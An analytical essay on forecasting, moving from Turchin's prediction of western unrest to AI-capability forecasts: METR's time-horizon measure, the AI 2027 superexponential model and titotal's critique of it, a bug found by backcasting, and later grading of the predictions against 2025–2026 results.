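Mass mobilisation rises when wages fall behind the economy, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. Elite mobilisation rises when too many ambitious people compete for powerful positions. State fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of the government. Because the index multiplies the three pressures, a 50% rise in each makes it 3.4 times as large. Turchin didn't publish the detailed equations for the United States until 2013, so readers of his 2010 letter couldn't check how he had reached his forecast.

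Turchin and Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in *PLOS ONE* in 2020. Using an international archive of political events, they found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other large western European countries.

The forecast got the direction right, but it was imprecise. The letter gave no probability, no size for the increase and no result that would have refuted it. It didn't name a measure of instability either, and demonstrations and riots are only two of the archive's eight categories of domestic conflict. If unrest was as likely to fall as to rise, a model that predicted a rise with certainty gets a Bayes factor of 2, which would raise a reader's belief in it from 20% to 33%. The predicted peak around 2020 was a riskier claim, but an assessment published in 2020 couldn't test it because a peak is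 visible only after the numbers have fallen.

The financial crisis of 2008 and the spread of social media could also explain a rise in unrest, whatever the number of surplus graduates. Historians have also doubted the older evidence. Daniel Szechi of the University of Manchester objected in *Nature* in 2012 that records survive of grain prices in a few medieval English towns, but not of how most ordinary people lived. The 50-year cycle rests on three peaks in one country, and the expected peak around 1820 did not occur.

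### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters of AI progress have been much more specific, partly because they have a number to forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on software tasks and compares the results with how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which the AI is predicted to have a given success rate.

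METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* measures how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

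METR (2026) reports that in its original dataset, released in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress since 2024 seemed faster, with the horizon doubling roughly every four months. The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

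### A curve that reaches infinity

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. They published the scenario in April 2025 with a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. They considered 2027 the most likely year for very advanced AI, but their median dates were later. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2030.

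The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that threshold at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, put it at a month and a half. The model gives roughly equal weight to an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same time, and a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It gives less weight to slowing growth.

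The superexponential curve starts at 15 minutes, and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. With *T*₀ for the first doubling time and *α* for the reduction, the time needed for *n* doublings is

$$t_n = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

As *n* grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into *T*₀/*α* = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in January 2029, 45 months after April 2025. The hyperbolic formula for world population also reached infinity on a definite date, but that date depended on how many people were alive, whereas this one doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

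The table gives the months needed to reach a threshold, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI in the research.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Equal doublings | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve that amounts to a difference of less than eight months. The last row comes from a Reddit user who set the full model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely arrival date in 2026.

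That experiment appears in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long analysis by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The critique accepts that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time can be a fair approximation over a short period, and the model does stop using the curve at the threshold. But titotal wanted strong evidence for such an odd shape and found very little.

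AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that it is a mistake to change the starting horizon alone, because the doubling time depends on how capable the AI is, and a much less capable AI would also be improving more slowly. Moving the whole curve later gives a sensible answer. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 36 doublings behind, its next doubling would take about 16 years, and its horizon would become infinite in about 163 years. This resolves the nanosecond puzzle only for someone who already accepts the curve, and it provides no evidence that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

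### One number with no uncertainty

The forecasters drew most of the model's inputs at random from ranges to allow for uncertainty, but they fixed *α* at 10% in every superexponential run and gave little justification for the value. With a ten-year threshold, lowering *α* to 5% delays arrival from 37 months to 51, and raising it to 15% brings arrival forward to 28. A sensitivity analysis would have shown that *α* should also be treated as uncertain, and Lifland gave it a range in an update soon afterwards.

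Lifland later tried to estimate the reduction from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He got about 7% per doubling when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. The forecasters kept the same equation for their next model, with a central value of 8% for the reduction, because they hadn't found a better one that was as simple.

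They give two arguments for expecting such a curve. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also think long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at some long tasks should improve at most of them. The first argument seems right if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't determine whether the curve bends at 15 minutes or at 15 years. The second is more useful for choosing *α*, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

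METR's data had 11 points, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three free parameters. One was the superexponential curve, with an *α* of 8.4%. The other also grew faster than exponentially but never became infinite. The two were almost impossible to tell apart on the data, so the historical record can't settle the choice between them. By 2030, though, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

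Then titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore some of the data. The dates are when each curve reaches the two thresholds.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
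| titotal's curve without an infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

The forecasters liked this exercise, but replied that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that combining a flawed model with judgement is better than using judgement alone. That is a reasonable defence of publishing a model, but it doesn't help much in choosing a row of the table.

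The more elaborate method, which the forecasters preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, with a ceiling they had chosen. But titotal looked for this curve in the simulation code and didn't find it. The forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human score, and they said the fitted curve had informed those dates. Readers could easily have mistaken the dates for the output of the fitted curve.

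### A backcast that found a bug

Both methods assume that AI speeds up AI research. In the model, the speed-up starts at about 1.1 times and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder. titotal ran the equation in reverse and got a research pace for 2022 of about 0.6 times the normal rate.

The critique concludes that current progress in the model is 66% faster than in 2022, but dividing the current value of 1.1 by the 2022 value of 0.6 gives 1.83, or 83% faster. To get 66%, the 2022 value would have to be about 0.66, so titotal may have rounded it to 0.6. Either percentage contradicts Jurkovic's own estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. A value below 1 also makes no sense, because it implies that AI tools were slowing research before most researchers had any.

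The forecasters traced this to a bug. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code calculated the speed-up as the geometric mean of 1.1 and Lifland's final speed-up of 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the amounts above 1, then add 1 back. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, which gives a speed-up of 1.87. The intended version can never fall below 1, and it lowers the midpoint speed-up by more than a third.

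Correcting this bug alone made the median arrival date nine months later. With Lifland's settings, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the forecasters made all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, and a few small ones of their own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

After the correction, the superexponential curve matched METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve matched the earliest points worse. The forecasters say the better match is largely luck, because they hadn't run a backcast (a check of the model against past data) before publishing. They say a backcast would have revealed the bug. It would have taken little effort, and fixing the bug would have changed the headline date by most of a year.

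### Grading the forecast

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, in significant part because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

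The 65% depends on how the group averaged. Using the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group disliked that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, but it hadn't said in advance which average it would use.

The grade for the time horizon depends even more on a choice made afterwards, which is which curve to count as the forecast. The 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does. But the graph that the group had published, and that two of them had shared when new AI systems came out, was a separate sketch, not a run of the model. It had its own bug, which made growth in 2025 too fast. Progress was at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve.

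In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the grading that raised the overall figure to about 75%. By mid-2026, the group's estimate was 70 to 90%, but they had dropped some of the old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so this estimate doesn't cover the same list as the earlier grading.

The group uses these grades to forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the scenario's events and their order are right and only its pace is wrong.

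### A cautious forecast, revised too soon

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a much better specified forecast. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best system at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

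Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the AI 2027 forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), also predicted faster progress than before. It shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 and moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

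*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results for publicly available systems on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

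If that week is about 40 hours at the usual 50% success rate, the result is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks since January, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable, and December isn't over. Still, the January forecast no longer looks bad. Cotra had abandoned it because of one new system, though the 95% interval for that system's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

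Also in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. When it was published, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November figure is the same, so there is no sign of the slowdown yet.

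### Evidence about the model's structure

Horizons have clearly grown faster than METR's seven-month trend, but it is much harder to tell whether each doubling takes less time than the last. The three curves in the table start at an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 and again exclude any help from AI in the research.

| Date | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
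|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| December 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| October 2027 | 25 hours | 81 hours | 344 hours |
| August 2028 | 119 hours | 553 hours | 237 years |

After 20 months, the superexponential curve gives the same horizon as a steady exponential that doubles every 3.6 months. Measured horizons are also too uncertain to separate curves that differ by a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is therefore the better measure to track. If the superexponential curve is right, it should have fallen to about 2.5 months by now and should reach about 1.5 months by October 2027.

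The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the AI 2027 curve, which starts at 15 minutes, inside this easy stretch, each doubling is easier than the last. Fithian's result suggests that at least the next few doublings are harder. Even if an AI improved at a constant rate, its horizon would have grown quickly through the easy stretch and then more slowly, and an analyst watching only the horizon could have mistaken the fast growth for accelerating progress.

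A stronger test compares two outputs of the model. The typical run that was on schedule at the end of 2025 has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR reports about one week, probably at a 50% success rate, which would make the 80% horizon even shorter. The reported horizon is therefore behind the one in that run.

The speed-up of research, however, appears to be ahead of the scenario. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than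 three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in the most aggressive version of their newer model.

In the original model, the speed-up depends on AI's progress towards the superhuman coder, which the time-horizon method measures using the time horizon. The speed-up and the horizon should therefore both arrive earlier than forecast or both arrive later. If one is early and the other late, the equation connecting them is wrong, whatever year the superhuman coder arrives. An average grade of 75% would hide this mismatch.

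But the evidence on the speed-up is weak. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Even a firm estimate would be better evidence about dates than about the feedback loop behind them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He updated strongly towards the first and moderately towards the second. More capable AI has evidently supplied much more research labour than he expected. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power for experiments also rules out the most pessimistic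 views of that bottleneck, though a shortage could still arise after the labour has grown further.

The time horizon may also be the wrong variable to extrapolate. By mid-2026 the AI 2027 forecasters no longer relied mainly on it, because they couldn't tell what length would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite length would. They gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons in AI 2027 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found them more than 100 times too long at an 80% success rate. METR's newer tests show a similar gap. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If automated research depends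 on judgement, a model can correctly extrapolate the horizon on checkable tasks and still give the wrong date for it.

Lifland and colleagues investigated why their newer model had failed to predict METR's estimate but reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they made a new forecast using only the simulated histories that match the estimate, along with several simpler extrapolations. All of these forecasts now predict that at some point in 2027 an AI company will prefer to rely on automated researchers alone rather than on the best human researchers without AI. Because the new forecast was fitted to METR's estimate, only later results can test it. It also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments do slow AI development and 2027 passes without such a system, the missed date won't count against the model.
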